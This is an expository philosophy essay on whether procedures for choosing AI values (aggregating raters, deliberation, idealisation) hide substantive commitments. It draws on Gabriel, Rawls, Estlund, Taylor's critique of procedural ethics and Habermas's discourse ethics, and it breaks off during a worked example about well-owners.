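# Substantive values inside procedures for deciding what AI systems should value

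## Why designers turn to procedures, and how a procedure can contain a value

Value alignment is the area of artificial intelligence (AI) research concerned with making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Some of the work is technical, because researchers need a way to get values into a machine. The rest is choosing the values, and people disagree about which to choose. Developers and researchers often answer "whose values?" with a procedure, which is a set of rules for reaching a decision without specifying the decision in advance. They collect judgements from many people, combine the judgements or have the people discuss them, and train the system on the result.

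Procedures attract designers because nobody has to declare that one morality is the correct one. But a procedure may itself rest on substantive commitments, meaning claims about what is good, right or due to people that others could reasonably ask someone to defend. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that procedural moral theories in general depend on goods, such as freedom and equal dignity, that their defenders fail to acknowledge. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas built and defended one of the best-known theories of the kind Taylor criticized. Their dispute predates current AI systems but bears directly on how people build them.

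### How values get into a system

Early AI programs often followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) contrasts one such program, the chess computer Deep Blue, with machine learning, in which a model learns its behaviour from data. In supervised learning, people label examples and the model learns to reproduce the labels. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In both cases, whoever supplies the labels or the reward decides what counts as doing well.

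Chatbots typically go through several such stages. A model first learns to continue text from a large body of writing. Then people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Further training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Developers can also write down their principles and have a model grade answers against them, which replaces some of the human rating. Suppose most raters mark an answer down whenever it takes sides on abortion. The trained system will tend to avoid taking sides, even though no one at the company decided that neutrality on abortion is a virtue.

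A developer cannot avoid moral philosophy by having an AI system learn values from people. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), written at DeepMind, considers systems that imitate a moral expert, infer values from the behaviour of large populations, or emerge from a simulated evolution that keeps the most moral candidates. Each approach requires the developer to answer a moral question first: who the expert is, whether the data should include the conduct of sociopaths and fundamentalists, or what makes one candidate more moral than another. Data cannot settle these questions, because data show what people do and believe, and people can be mistaken.

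The techniques used to build AI systems are not neutral either. A reinforcement learner maximises a total over time. This suits act utilitarianism (the theory that the right action is the one producing the greatest happiness overall) but suits rights poorly, since a right is a claim that an individual keeps however much overriding it would increase the total. Gabriel concludes that there is "no way to 'bracket out' normative questions altogether", but his conclusion is about techniques. It leaves open whether the remedy he recommends, a fair process for choosing the values, could keep those questions at a distance.

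### Why a fair process and not a true theory

He argues that none of the major moral theories is likely to hold the whole truth, since each (at least in the Western traditions) either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if one of them were true and its holders were sure of it, they would be unable to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would then mean imposing it on people who reject it, and could end in domination. He therefore thinks designers should instead ask what would be a fair way to decide which principles AI should follow when people don't agree about morality.

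The argument is persuasive, and it is a moral argument. Imposing values on people is wrong only if they have some standing to object. Gabriel acknowledges that the approaches he borrows from political theory "start from the conviction that people are free and equal". Someone who believed that the wise ought to rule the foolish would not be troubled by the charge of domination and would see no need for a procedure. The preference for procedures is therefore already a substantive commitment. Gabriel declares this commitment, but an engineer who adopts his conclusion without the premise leaves it unstated.

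### Aggregation, deliberation, idealisation

The procedures fall into three families. Aggregation uses a function, called an aggregation rule, to turn many people's reported rankings or ratings into one collective choice or ranking. A referendum uses such a rule, and so does a developer who averages raters' scores. In deliberation, participants exchange reasons, and may change their minds, before a result is fixed. The approach to alignment that Gabriel calls democratic draws on both aggregation and deliberation, because it arrives at principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement.

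Idealisation replaces what people say they want with what they would want if better informed or more reflective. The motive is respectable because, as Gabriel points out, people sometimes want things that harm them or have wishes about other people's private lives, and people who have adapted to deprivation may want too little. The most ambitious scheme he mentions is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", an integrated version of what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

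In practice the families mix. A citizens' panel, for example, may hear experts, argue for a weekend and then vote. The "veil of ignorance", proposed by the American political philosopher John Rawls, is harder to classify. Behind the veil, imaginary parties choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. This is closest to idealisation, since no actual person gives the judgements that count, but it works by removing information rather than adding it.

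### What a procedure can do for its result

Rawls also supplied the standard account of how a procedure can make a result just. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) distinguishes three cases. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the result and a procedure sure to meet it. For example, suppose several people have to divide a cake and agree that equal shares are right. If one person cuts and takes the last piece, he will cut equally, since that secures him the largest piece he can get. A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. There is an independent standard, that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no feasible set of rules always meets it. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and a fair procedure makes the result fair. When people place a series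 of fair bets, whatever distribution of cash they end up with is fair because the bets were fair.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, calls both the cake and the trial "impure" because the justice of the results determines the justice of the procedure. In a pure case, such as a lottery, the procedure makes the result just.

Even pure procedural justice depends on conditions outside the procedure. Rawls stipulates that the gamblers' bets are voluntary, that no one cheats and that each bet has a zero expectation of gain. When he applies the idea to income and wealth, he requires just background institutions and accepts the resulting distribution as just only if it stays "within a certain range". He adds that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. An existing distribution of money isn't justified just because fair gambles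 could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

Designers who want to stay out of moral theory would presumably like their procedures to be pure in Rawls's sense, but they seldom are. Gabriel wants a process that can deal with widespread moral error, such as earlier societies' acceptance of serious injustices as normal. Error is possible only if there is something to be wrong about, so on his own account choosing values for AI resembles a trial more than a lottery. Idealisation cannot be pure either, because nobody carries out the ideal procedure.

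### Where a value can sit, and when it is covert

To say that a procedure "contains" a value is vague until one says where. There are four places to look.

- The rules themselves. "One person, one vote" gives every participant the same weight, and a rule about who may participate decides whose views have any weight at all.
- The reason for adopting the rules. Two committees may count hands in exactly the same way, one because its members think each person's judgement deserves equal respect, the other because counting hands is quick.
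- The description of what people are to judge. "Which answer do you like better?", "Which answer is better for the person who asked?" and "Which answer is morally right?" can draw three different verdicts from the same rater. Whoever writes the instruction has chosen between preferences, interests and values as the thing to align with, and Gabriel takes some trouble to show how far apart these are.
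- The limits on permitted results. Gabriel thinks it may be necessary to build constraints into a technology against oppressive practices, even where those practices have wide support in the society concerned. The "certain range" in Rawls is a limit of the same sort.

Of these, the reason for adopting the rules is the easiest to miss, because readers will not find it in the rules themselves, whether in the code or on the ballot paper.

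It is not a flaw for a procedure to contain a value, but it is a problem when the value is concealed. A covert commitment is a substantive commitment that a procedure needs but that its defenders leave unstated or deny having. A procedure needs a value if someone who rejects the value would have no reason to accept the procedure. If such a person could still have reason to accept it, the value is just something that some supporters believe.

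The second question needs care because people can have a reason to accept almost anything. A nobleman who thinks his opinion is worth ten of his tenants' might agree to equal votes to avoid a revolt. That reason does not support what defenders of voting usually claim, which is that the result is fair and the losers ought to abide by it. The only reasons that count in the test are those that support what the defenders claim for the procedure. The same voting rule can therefore carry a covert commitment under one defence and none under another.

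### The coin toss

The most familiar argument for voting is that it is fair because everyone gets an equal say. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "fair proceduralism" for the view that democratic decisions get their authority from this fairness alone. He objects that tossing a coin is fair too. Suppose the candidates were chosen in the usual way, but a coin toss replaced the vote. Every citizen would have an equal chance of changing the outcome, "since no one has any". If an election's authority came only from fairness, the toss would have as much authority as the vote. Hardly anyone can accept that, so people who prefer voting must have some further reason.

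Estlund makes this point precise with a condition he calls full anonymity. A procedure is fully anonymous if its result would stay the same whatever changed about the people concerned. A coin toss satisfies this condition, but majority rule does not, because changing enough votes changes the result. Majority rule satisfies a weaker condition, which is that the result stays the same if the same votes are reassigned among the voters. If f(v₁, …, vₙ) is the decision that a rule f produces from the votes of n people, the weaker condition requires that reordering the votes leave f unchanged. Full anonymity requires that f not depend on the votes or on anything else about the voters.

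Suppose ninety of a hundred people want policy A and ten want policy B. Majority rule is certain to choose A, drawing one ballot at random chooses A with probability 0.9, and flipping a coin chooses A with probability 0.5. All three methods give each person the same weight, but they differ in how much the number of supporters matters. The view that this number should matter is a claim about which decisions are good, and it does not follow from treating people equally.

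Adding discussion before the decision does not help. Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, describes a "Post-Deliberative Coin Flip" in which citizens argue as long as they like, then choose at random among the options that still have at least one supporter. Everyone has a fair chance to speak, and being unpopular does not make an option less likely to be chosen. People who find this absurd probably think that argument improves decisions, or that decisions ought to follow the reasons participants found convincing, and both are claims about results.

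One objection is that Estlund's argument succeeds only because he defines fairness narrowly. On a richer definition, a fair procedure takes due account of what each person wants, which a coin toss does not. Estlund answers that we often consider a coin toss a fair way to resolve a dispute, even though it ignores everyone's preferences. That seems right about ordinary usage. But the objection would not rescue fair proceduralism even if it succeeded, because fairness that includes heeding people's wishes is a more substantive value than neutrality, and those who rely on it have to say so.

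Estlund's account of what voting adds is easier to dispute. He thinks people want their views to count because they expect those views to be intelligent, or at least better than a coin flip. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) compares democracy with a jury, whose verdict has moral force even when it is mistaken because properly run trials have some tendency to get things right. A simpler explanation could be that people prefer voting because it tends to produce what more people favour. Estlund accepts that this explanation would put the debate on the right footing, since the two sides would then be arguing about which standards for results are too controversial to use. Which explanation is correct hardly matters here, because both put a value into voting that the word "fair" doesn't cover.

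### Trying the test on three rules

Two friends can toss a coin to choose a restaurant without any opinion about human equality, since each may think her own taste superior and simply want to eat. But if two applicants toss for a job and call the result fair, they are assuming that neither has a better claim to the job. If one of them is plainly better qualified, the toss ignores it. Someone also has to decide which two options the coin stands for. We tacitly limit which results we accept as well. Estlund notes that when there is some good to share out, we do not think it fair to give all of it to the winner of a toss.

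Majority voting depends on the claim that numbers should count, since a person who rejects that claim has no reason to prefer a vote to a coin toss. Fair proceduralists leave this commitment covert when they say that they rely only on fair treatment, which Estlund calls "false advertising". Gabriel, by contrast, openly states the advantages he sees in voting, though each is open to dispute: majority rule reflects autonomy, because more people end up living under rules they have endorsed; one person, one vote embodies equality; and votes may lead to better decisions. Majority rule also usually comes with limits on results. Estlund gives the example of a society that votes, by a perfectly democratic procedure, to disenfranchise women. Even theorists who value nothing in politics except democracy itself would reject that result, because it undermines democratic procedure from then on.

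A unanimity rule gives every participant a veto. Its defenders generally appeal to the value of consent, since no new rule can bind anyone who has not agreed to it. They are less likely to mention that the existing arrangement stays in place if the participants fail to agree, so a single person can block a change that everyone else wants. The rule gives participants equal power but strongly favours the status quo. Someone who thinks the existing arrangement is unjust has little reason to accept unanimity as a fair way of deciding whether to change it. Justifying the rule therefore also requires the claim that it is acceptable to keep the status quo when participants disagree, and a defence that mentions only consent leaves this claim hidden.

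### Autonomy and equal dignity

Two values, autonomy and equal dignity, recur in arguments for procedures, often together. Autonomy is a person's standing to direct their own life and to live only under rules they could accept. Equal dignity is the claim that every person has a right to the same basic respect, regardless of rank, creed or ability. Gabriel's phrase "free and equal" joins the two, but they are separate claims, and a procedure can contain either one alone.

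The coin toss already comes close to equality without autonomy, because it treats everybody the same and lets nobody decide anything. Estlund discusses a less trivial case, an old puzzle about whether a government could replace elections by using electrodes to find out what citizens want and then acting as if they had voted. Even if the machine were accurate and counted everyone equally, policy would follow people's attitudes but the people would not be ruling. He compares this to a guest who has asked a friend never to invite him to dinner just because he would like to be invited. The friend correctly guesses that he would like an invitation, and invites him for that reason. The guest gets what he wants but can still take offence, because the friend ignored his request. Estlund asks those who claim to know what the people want better than the people's own votes show it, "You might be correct,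 but what makes you boss?" The same question applies, with little adjustment, to an AI system that infers preferences from behaviour without ever asking people what they want.

One could object that the mind-reading machine also violates equal dignity, because ignoring what people say is disrespectful. Perhaps it does, if respecting people includes respecting their decisions, but then it violates dignity only because dignity is taken to include autonomy. A society that gave every member the same attentive care without being asked would still treat them as equals in one reasonable sense.

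A procedure can include autonomy without including equal dignity. Suppose a few households own the only well in a village, where no household has to accept an arrangement it has not agreed to. The households without water agree to bow to the owners in the street, to marry only with their permission and to enter by the back door. Everyone has consented and nobody cheated, so the arrangement satisfies the unanimity rule. Most people will say that the households without water could not really refuse. That is a good answer, but it adds a requirement that the parties meet on roughly equal terms before their consent settles anything. The consent rule did not contain that requirement, and someone who believed that well-owners are better people could accept the rule and reject the requirement.

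## Taylor's argument that procedural theories depend on goods they do not name

Taylor calls it strong evaluation when someone judges some aims to be worthier than others, whatever he happens to desire. Someone who objects to the well-owners' terms is making this kind of judgement. If he stopped minding that his neighbours had to bow in the street for their water, his friends might well think he had become a coarser man, whereas nobody would think worse of him if he stopped disliking coffee. Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, explains that a person cannot nullify a strong evaluation by lacking the corresponding desire.

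Taylor thinks nobody lives without strong evaluation. This claim rests on his view, set out by DeSouza (1998) in *Models of Moral Philosophy*, that everyone faces questions about what it is good to be or do, and that a person's answers make up her sense of who she is. The answers differ greatly across cultures, but Taylor believes that the questions have roughly the same form in all of them. He offers this as a description of how people make sense of their lives. He grants that it may be wrong in detail and that a critic is free to offer a better one.

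Taylor distinguishes three kinds of goods. Suppose an accountant loves her family, plays the cello and enjoys being well paid. These are life goods, which give a life meaning and purpose. Her brother asks her to hide his firm's debts from its pensioners. She doesn't want to quarrel with him, but she refuses because she thinks cheating people is unjust, and she judges what she owes her family by whether it is just. Justice is her hypergood, a good that ranks above her other goods and that she uses to judge them. Taylor's modern examples of hypergoods are universal justice, benevolence and freedom. If someone asks her why justice ranks so high, she may say that every human being has a dignity nobody may trade away, or that we are all children of God. She is then describing a constitutive good, which makes sense of her other goods and moves her to live by them. People who share a hypergood can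 disagree about the constitutive good that supports it.

The upper layers, hypergoods and constitutive goods, are not sharply distinct. Van Buuren (2016), in *The Difference between Moral Sources and Hypergoods*, finds Taylor's descriptions of hypergoods and of "moral sources" (the role that constitutive goods play when they inspire people) so similar that readers have to work out the difference themselves. Equal dignity could be either a hypergood or a constitutive good, but the case against procedural theories doesn't depend on how the two are distinguished.

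### The argument in steps

Taylor made his case at length in *Sources of the Self* (1989), a history of the modern idea of what it is to be a person. In its first part he complains that moral philosophers ask what it is right to do but not what it is good to be or to love. He says they see their job as finding a criterion or procedure from which all and only our obligations follow. In *Précis of Sources of the Self*, Taylor (1994) said that a "multi-levelled understanding of the good" was absent from much contemporary moral philosophy, and that this reflected badly on it.

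Taylor calls the failing "inarticulacy". Scripter points out that Taylor concedes a lot by choosing this word, since an inarticulate person has something to express but cannot find the words for it. So Taylor thinks procedural theorists have ideals worth keeping, and that their theories would become coherent if restated with those ideals included. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly observed that Taylor strongly attacks Kantian and utilitarian theory, but aims to suggest "that we have more moral resources than we have thought".

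Taylor turned the complaint on Habermas in an essay called "Language and Society". Habermas's theory, discourse ethics, holds that a moral norm is valid if everyone affected could accept it in free and equal argument. Taylor imagines someone asking why he should try to reach rational understanding with other people at all. In the passage that DeSouza quotes, this person points out that he has "other aims, other interests". Taylor's view is that only strong evaluation can answer him. In premises, the argument runs like this:

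1. People who defend a procedure expect its verdict to override the participants' other aims.
2. Only a judgement that following the procedure is worthier than pursuing those aims explains why the verdict should override them.
3. Procedural theorists keep judgements of that kind out of the foundations of their theories.
4. So procedural theorists rely on goods that they cannot acknowledge.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, a procedural theory depends on some good, but it doesn't follow that anyone has hidden it. Taylor needs premise 3 to show that this substantive commitment is covert.

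DeSouza illustrates the dependence with Kant. Kant's moral law forbids a person to steal. He obeys out of respect for the law, and to respect it is to rank it above whatever he could gain by stealing. DeSouza then suggests that in discourse ethics, the ban on coercion expresses a devotion to freedom, and the equal right to take part expresses a belief in universal justice. Taylor thinks readers overlook these goods because they already share a picture of humanity in which discussion and rational agreement are central, and they don't notice that this picture helps make the theory convincing to them.

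### Why the verdict should win

The first premise is false of some procedures. Two friends who toss a coin to choose a restaurant may ignore the result if neither likes it, and a company that averages its raters' scores because averaging is cheap does not claim that the average has authority. The premise is true when a procedure's defenders say the losers ought to abide by the result. Taylor thinks it is also true of anything we would call moral, because precedence over mere desires and preferences is part of what "moral" means. People who reject that precedence, such as Nietzsche, attack "morality" itself.

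The philosopher Susan Wolf, whom Scripter discusses at length, doesn't agree that morality always takes precedence. She thinks that when morality conflicts with what gives someone's life meaning, we sometimes have reason to be grateful if the person doesn't do what morality requires. Taylor partly agrees. He doesn't think a concert pianist has to give up her career to raise a few extra dollars for Oxfam. So the first premise is safe if it means that morality takes precedence over whatever a person merely happens to want, but not if it means precedence over everything.

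The second premise depends on the word "only". Self-interest can also explain why people obey. A nobleman who accepts equal votes to avoid a revolt has a reason to respect the count, at least until he has enough soldiers to put a revolt down. Upbringing can explain obedience too, but in his reply to DeSouza (*Eidos*, 1998), Taylor distinguishes two meanings of "Why be moral?" It can mean "What in fact gets people to act morally?", and then the answer may vary with circumstances, or it may be that we should socialise people properly. Taylor thinks Habermas understands the question this way, whereas Taylor himself is asking what gives moral demands their standing over other demands. A man who discovers that he tells the truth only because his mother was strict still doesn't know whether it would be wrong to lie to get a job.

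Consistency is the rival explanation that matters most for Habermas, because he tries to derive a moral procedure from the rules of argument. As Taylor describes it, anyone who calls a norm valid is claiming that the best arguments support it, so he contradicts himself if he can keep the norm only by shutting other people out of the discussion. Philosophers have debated this a good deal, but Taylor grants it for the sake of discussion and asks why a "pragmatic paradox" should stop anyone who believes he is called to a greater cause. His examples are the classless society, the rule of supermen and the final victory of orthodoxy.

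A revolutionary might ban his opponents' newspapers and still insist that argument has proved his programme right. If someone points out the contradiction, he can admit it, regret it and keep the ban, because he cares more about the revolution than about consistency. To tell him that his priorities are wrong, a critic has to go beyond the contradiction and say that the people he silences matter more than he thinks, which is a judgement of worth.

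A defender of Habermas can fairly answer that a proof is no worse for failing to deter a fanatic, and that the revolutionary is mistaken whether or not he cares. But on the point Taylor concedes, the revolutionary's mistake is claiming to have won the argument, and he can withdraw that claim while continuing to ban newspapers.

The revolutionary is a problem for Taylor as well. A revolutionary who ranks the revolution above consistency can also rank it above human dignity, and naming that good will not stop him. Taylor accepts something like this when he writes that he can still entertain a challenge to morality even after he has made clear what gives it its status for him. He thinks a study of moral experience can show people what they must already recognise to have taken up the moral standpoint, and what they cannot "genuinely and lucidly repudiate" while they occupy it, but nobody has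 to take it up. Taylor is therefore no better able than Habermas to win the argument with the revolutionary, although he describes it better.

### Who belongs in the discussion

Taylor's reply contains a further argument, which seems to me more damaging because it doesn't depend on what moves anyone.

Taylor thinks discourse ethics captures something important, since even people who reject universalism accept that they have to reason with some others. If they failed to convince those others, or simply manipulated them, their conclusion would lose its standing in their own eyes. But they may define this group narrowly, excluding bourgeois class enemies or admitting only supermen. Some defenders of animal rights define it more broadly than Habermas does and require that a norm be acceptable to all sentient beings, including those that cannot argue. Taylor concludes that only "substantive moral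 insights, concerning human good and mutual commitment" can decide who belongs in the group.

A party member who argues scrupulously with his comrades but never with the bourgeoisie is not obviously contradicting himself. He can say that his norms rest on the best arguments of everyone whose arguments count. To show that he is contradicting himself, Habermas has to show that the rules of argument already require the party member to listen to anyone able to speak. The animal-rights case is even harder for Habermas, because no rule about how to treat other speakers settles what we owe to animals that will never speak.

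Taylor also explains how philosophers come to overlook the good. Proceduralists, he says, claim that we can settle moral questions without drawing on ideas about the good life, and that the answers take precedence over those ideas. The first claim looks plausible because Kant and Habermas each devised a criterion of obligation that doesn't mention the good. But a criterion can pick out the right things without explaining why they matter. Someone who knew only how to read a thermometer could identify patients with a fever without knowing why a fever was worth treating.

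Taylor says that he and many other modern people feel the pull of the demand to adopt the norm that everyone can accept. They feel it because they have come to believe that human beings as such have a dignity that outweighs differences of creed and culture. Their sense of this dignity draws on ideas of bodily integrity, freedom and flourishing, which also help define their view of a good life. If Taylor is right, moral questions are not independent of the good life, so there is no separate body of moral answers to take precedence over it.

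### A theorist's motives

Some of Taylor's remarks are easy to answer. In a sentence from *Sources of the Self* that Scripter quotes, he claims that visions of the good inspire even defenders of "the most antiseptic procedural ethic", though they don't acknowledge it. That may be true, but a theorist's motives need not be premises of her theory. Mathematicians have worked for money, for fame and for the glory of God, and none of these is a premise in any theorem. If a philosopher designs a voting rule because she loves freedom, a reader who doesn't share that love can still check whether the rule treats voters alike.

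This reply answers remarks about what inspires theorists, but it doesn't address the question in "Language and Society", which is asked by someone the procedure will bind. A reader who accepts a theorem usually has nothing to give up, whereas a person who loses a fair vote may have to abandon a plan she cared about, and she can reasonably ask why she should. Whatever answers her question is part of the case for the procedure, even if the designer never thought of it.

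### Justice among other goods

DeSouza counts three lines of criticism in Taylor's writings on Habermas. One is the question "Why be moral?", and another is that justice is one good among many. Over a lifetime, a person has to balance goods that compete for her time and loyalty, without a rule for doing so. Taylor calls the skill this takes *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Questions of justice range from those that "cry to heaven for vengeance" to minor inequities, and questions about the good life range from small enrichments to what gives a life its meaning, so it would be odd if the smallest injustice always outweighed the largest question about how to live.

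Societies face the same difficulty. Suppose a small nation wants to require schooling in its own language so that the language will survive, and some parents want to choose another. Habermas can reply that his theory is about justifying norms, and that people discover which of several justified principles fits a case only when they apply them. DeSouza thinks this reply preserves the theory's claim to universality but makes the theory less useful in practice. Even with this reply, anyone who says that justice must come first whenever it conflicts with the survival of a language has ranked one good above another, and so has a hypergood.

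Taylor makes a parallel case against liberals who want the state to be neutral between ways of life. DeSouza's *Content and Context in the Philosophy of Charles Taylor* (1998) gives two of Taylor's examples: social programmes inevitably favour some interests over others when they allocate resources, and laws can be biased against same-sex couples. A critic could reply that biased laws call for more neutrality. The point about resources is harder to answer, because a government has to choose what to spend its money on.

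The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka replied to *Sources of the Self* in "The Ethics of Inarticulacy" (*Inquiry*, 1991). He argues that Taylor has misunderstood modern theorists, who relocate questions about the good life rather than suppress them. They distinguish a general conception of the good from specific ones, a procedure for assessing ways of life from the results of using it, and what society may enforce from what individuals take on voluntarily. A liberal can hold, for example, that everyone has an interest in being able to examine and revise a plan of life. This is a fairly definite view about the good, but it leaves open whether the plan should include religion or music.

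Kymlicka also defends a division of labour. In a passage that Scripter quotes, he says that theorists concentrate on morality because they think people already attend to the good life in their "non-moral modes of thinking and acting". He agrees that making qualitative judgements about the good is important, but he wants Taylor to explain why moral philosophers have to be the ones to make them.

Taylor replied in the same issue that if Kymlicka were right, criticising moral philosophers for neglecting the good would be like complaining that palaeontologists do not study the Second World War. But real choices, he argues, involve moral principles, goods, interests, and our own and other people's futures all at once. Unless someone can show in advance that some of these always take precedence, philosophers should not divide the subject into "watertight compartments", because they need to understand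 the good to know when their moral principles should give way to it. He adds that "a quite different view of the human condition" separates him from Kymlicka and from proceduralists in general.

Taylor's reply answers Kymlicka's point about the division of labour but not much of the rest of his article. Scripter separates two things that Taylor may mean when he says that the good is always primary to the right. People may need a view of the good to weigh their obligations against everything else in their lives, or to see an obligation as more than a compulsion. Taylor's reply to Kymlicka is about weighing, whereas his argument about procedures is about what makes an obligation binding. And if a liberal says openly that people have an interest in revising their plans, he has declared a substantive commitment, so Taylor would be right that the theory needs a good but wrong that its defenders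 cannot name one.

The third premise therefore has to be checked theorist by theorist. It fits Habermas well, since he writes that his moral principle makes "razor-sharp cuts" between the good and the just, and that moral theory can contribute nothing to answering "Why be moral?" It doesn't fit Kymlicka's liberal, or Gabriel when he starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. Scripter largely sides with Taylor but thinks Taylor oversimplifies modern theories by treating them as machines for producing decisions. Scripter finds that R. M. Hare's utilitarianism and Barbara Herman's neo-Kantian ethics both make room for the good, though in ways that still leave them open to Taylor's criticism.

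### Where the split between the right and the good comes from

Taylor's remaining criticism is that the sharp distinction between the right and the good belongs to one historical outlook. He says one couldn't ask an Aristotelian or a Thomist (a follower of Thomas Aquinas) to accept it, let alone people from other cultures. For Aristotle, being just is part of living well, so the right can't be sharply separated from the good. DeSouza traces the modern appeal of the distinction at least to the Wars of Religion, after which the principle of toleration took hold in Europe. People who could not agree about salvation had good reason to look for rules that didn't depend on it.

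Habermas knows this history but interprets it differently. He thinks societies separate moral questions from questions about the good life as they become more rational. Taylor calls this kind of account an "acultural" theory of modernity because it explains the modern West by a change that any culture could undergo, such as the growth of reason. He prefers a "cultural" theory, in which the modern West is a new culture with its own understanding of persons and of the good. He denies that this leads to relativism, arguing that we can understand what lay behind Aztec human sacrifice better than the conquistadors did and "still judge that it is well that the practice has ceased".

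The distinction's Western origin doesn't refute it, since an idea can arise in one place and be true everywhere, as the history of mathematics shows. But if thoughtful people in other traditions have argued about justice for centuries without separating it from the good life, Habermas can't assume that reasoning about justice requires the separation and has to defend that claim to them. Taylor believes that some core demands should belong to everyone's ethical outlook, and he later looked for agreement on them among people who would justify them differently.

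### A strong claim and a weak claim

Taylor's argument contains two claims, one stronger than the other, and a reader can accept one without the other. The stronger claim is that no procedure has any force unless it rests on a good. Taylor comes close to making this claim in his essay "Justice After Virtue", quoted by Scripter, where he says that "any theory which claims to make the right primary" really rests on a notion of the good and would become incoherent if its defenders denied this. The weaker claim is that the particular theories he criticises do in fact rest on freedom and equal respect.

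Whether the strong claim is true depends on what counts as a good. If a good is anything that gives a person a reason to comply, including peace or a quiet life, the claim is true but trivial, and it reveals nothing about any particular procedure. If a good must be worthier than what a person happens to want, Taylor has to rule out every other explanation of a procedure's force. Two exhausted armies, for example, might draw lots for a valley and keep to the result because each dreads more fighting and knows that the other does too. Neither regards the other as its equal or sees anything noble in drawing lots. Taylor could reply that the lots are useful but have no moral force. That seems right, but it limits the strong claim to procedures whose defenders say that people ought to comply even when it doesn't suit them.

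The weak claim doesn't require a general theory of obligation, and one can test it by removing the good in question. If we remove only equal dignity from discourse ethics, a believer in the rule of supermen can argue honestly with other supermen, treat whatever they agree on as valid, and see no reason to consult anybody else. If we remove autonomy, a wise guardian could work out which norms everyone would accept and impose them without discussion. In both cases, discourse ethics can no longer justify requiring everyone affected to take part in free and equal argument.

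The weak claim therefore looks correct for discourse ethics, unless the rules of argument alone can supply what equal dignity and autonomy seemed to supply. Habermas says they can, because he thinks anyone who argues seriously has already granted others an equal and uncoerced part in the discussion.

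## Habermas's attempt to derive a moral procedure from the rules of argument

The well-owners' terms satisfied the consent rule, which did not require the parties to meet on a roughly equal footing. Habermas wants to add that requirement without basing it on a belief in human dignity that others may not hold. He looks for a basis in the practice of arguing, which he assumes exists in every culture and has no substitute.

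Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, imagines a community whose members once shared a morality and have lost it. They still have practical conflicts and still think reasons can settle them. They first try to work out a common view of how to live, but fail because their strong evaluations (Taylor's term) lead them to rival conceptions of the good. All they still have in common is that they are arguing with one another, so they look to the form of the argument itself for guidance.

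Habermas assumes that the people in his account don't want to settle their conflicts by violence or even by compromise. He also assumes that when their first attempt fails, they keep reasoning rather than fall back on "a mere modus vivendi", an arrangement that each side tolerates because it is convenient for now. These assumptions exclude the two exhausted armies that drew lots for a valley. A theory may begin with people who want to agree for good reasons, but Habermas has then excluded, before the derivation starts, anyone who would rather bargain.

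### From a claim to a test

Habermas starts from what people do when they call something right. If a woman tells her neighbour that he ought not to charge for drinking water, she is doing more than reporting her annoyance, because he can ask her why and she owes him a reason. Habermas thinks rightness resembles truth in this respect, since a person who claims either must be ready to defend the claim against objections. The resemblance is only partial, because he doesn't believe in an independent order of moral facts that her statement could match. If the villagers agree, after a careful discussion, that the well is forty metres deep, their agreement is evidence of its depth but doesn't determine it. By contrast, their agreement that a norm deserves recognition is part of what makes the norm valid.

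Next he asks what people have to take for granted in order to argue at all. He calls these things presuppositions of argument, and he thinks four matter most:

1. Nobody may shut out a person who could make a relevant contribution.
2. All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. Participants mean what they say.
4. Nobody is under coercion, external or internal, so that only the better reasons move people to answer yes or no.

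Habermas knows that real discussions seldom meet these conditions. But he claims that someone who tries to convince another person must treat them as met closely enough, because otherwise the other person's agreement would be no evidence that the reasons were good.

For Habermas, a speaker who denies a presupposition of argument while arguing commits a performative self-contradiction, because what he asserts conflicts with what he must assume in asserting it. Suppose an owner says, "I convinced the tenants that my terms are fair by threatening to cut off their water." The threat may well have made them say yes, but a threat doesn't convince anyone that terms are fair. Habermas uses such contradictions to show which presuppositions nobody can avoid. Taylor objected that a revolutionary may not care about contradicting himself. One can also ask whether the derivation succeeds for someone who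 does care.

The people in the story now need an account of what it means to justify a norm. Habermas supplies one in the discourse principle (D), under which a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, a discussion about what to do that meets the four conditions. He adds that the agreement must rest on reasons that convince people. A contract would not be enough, because each party signs it for his own advantage. Two landlords who fix a rent that suits them both have made a contract, but neither has to think the rent fair.

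(D) describes what valid norms would look like but doesn't explain how to argue for one. For that, Habermas introduces the principle of universalisation, (U). Under (U), a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each person's interests and value-orientations.

The words "each" and "jointly" make (U) demanding. Each person affected by a norm must be able to accept its consequences for everyone affected, not only for themselves. Habermas says this takes more than empathy, because people may have to revise how they describe themselves and one another, including the words they use.

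### The well-owners' norm

Suppose an owner proposes that whoever owns a well may set any terms for its use. The villagers ask what would happen if everyone observed this norm. Owners would gain rent, labour and deference, and everyone else would need their permission to marry. As a side effect, people who depend on the owners for water would be afraid to criticise them in public. Each villager then has to consider these results from the position of everyone affected. The norm fails because a tenant with no other source of water could accept the results only out of need, which gives her a reason to submit but no reason to think the terms right.

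The schoolteacher proposes instead that owners must let everyone draw drinking water and may charge each household its share of the upkeep. One family objects that its faith requires washing before prayer, and that a drinking ration will not cover this. The objection counts even though nobody else shares the faith, because (U) covers value-orientations as well as interests. An earlier wording of (U) mentioned only interests. The villagers change the norm to allow for washing. The new norm is valid if everyone could accept its results for everyone.

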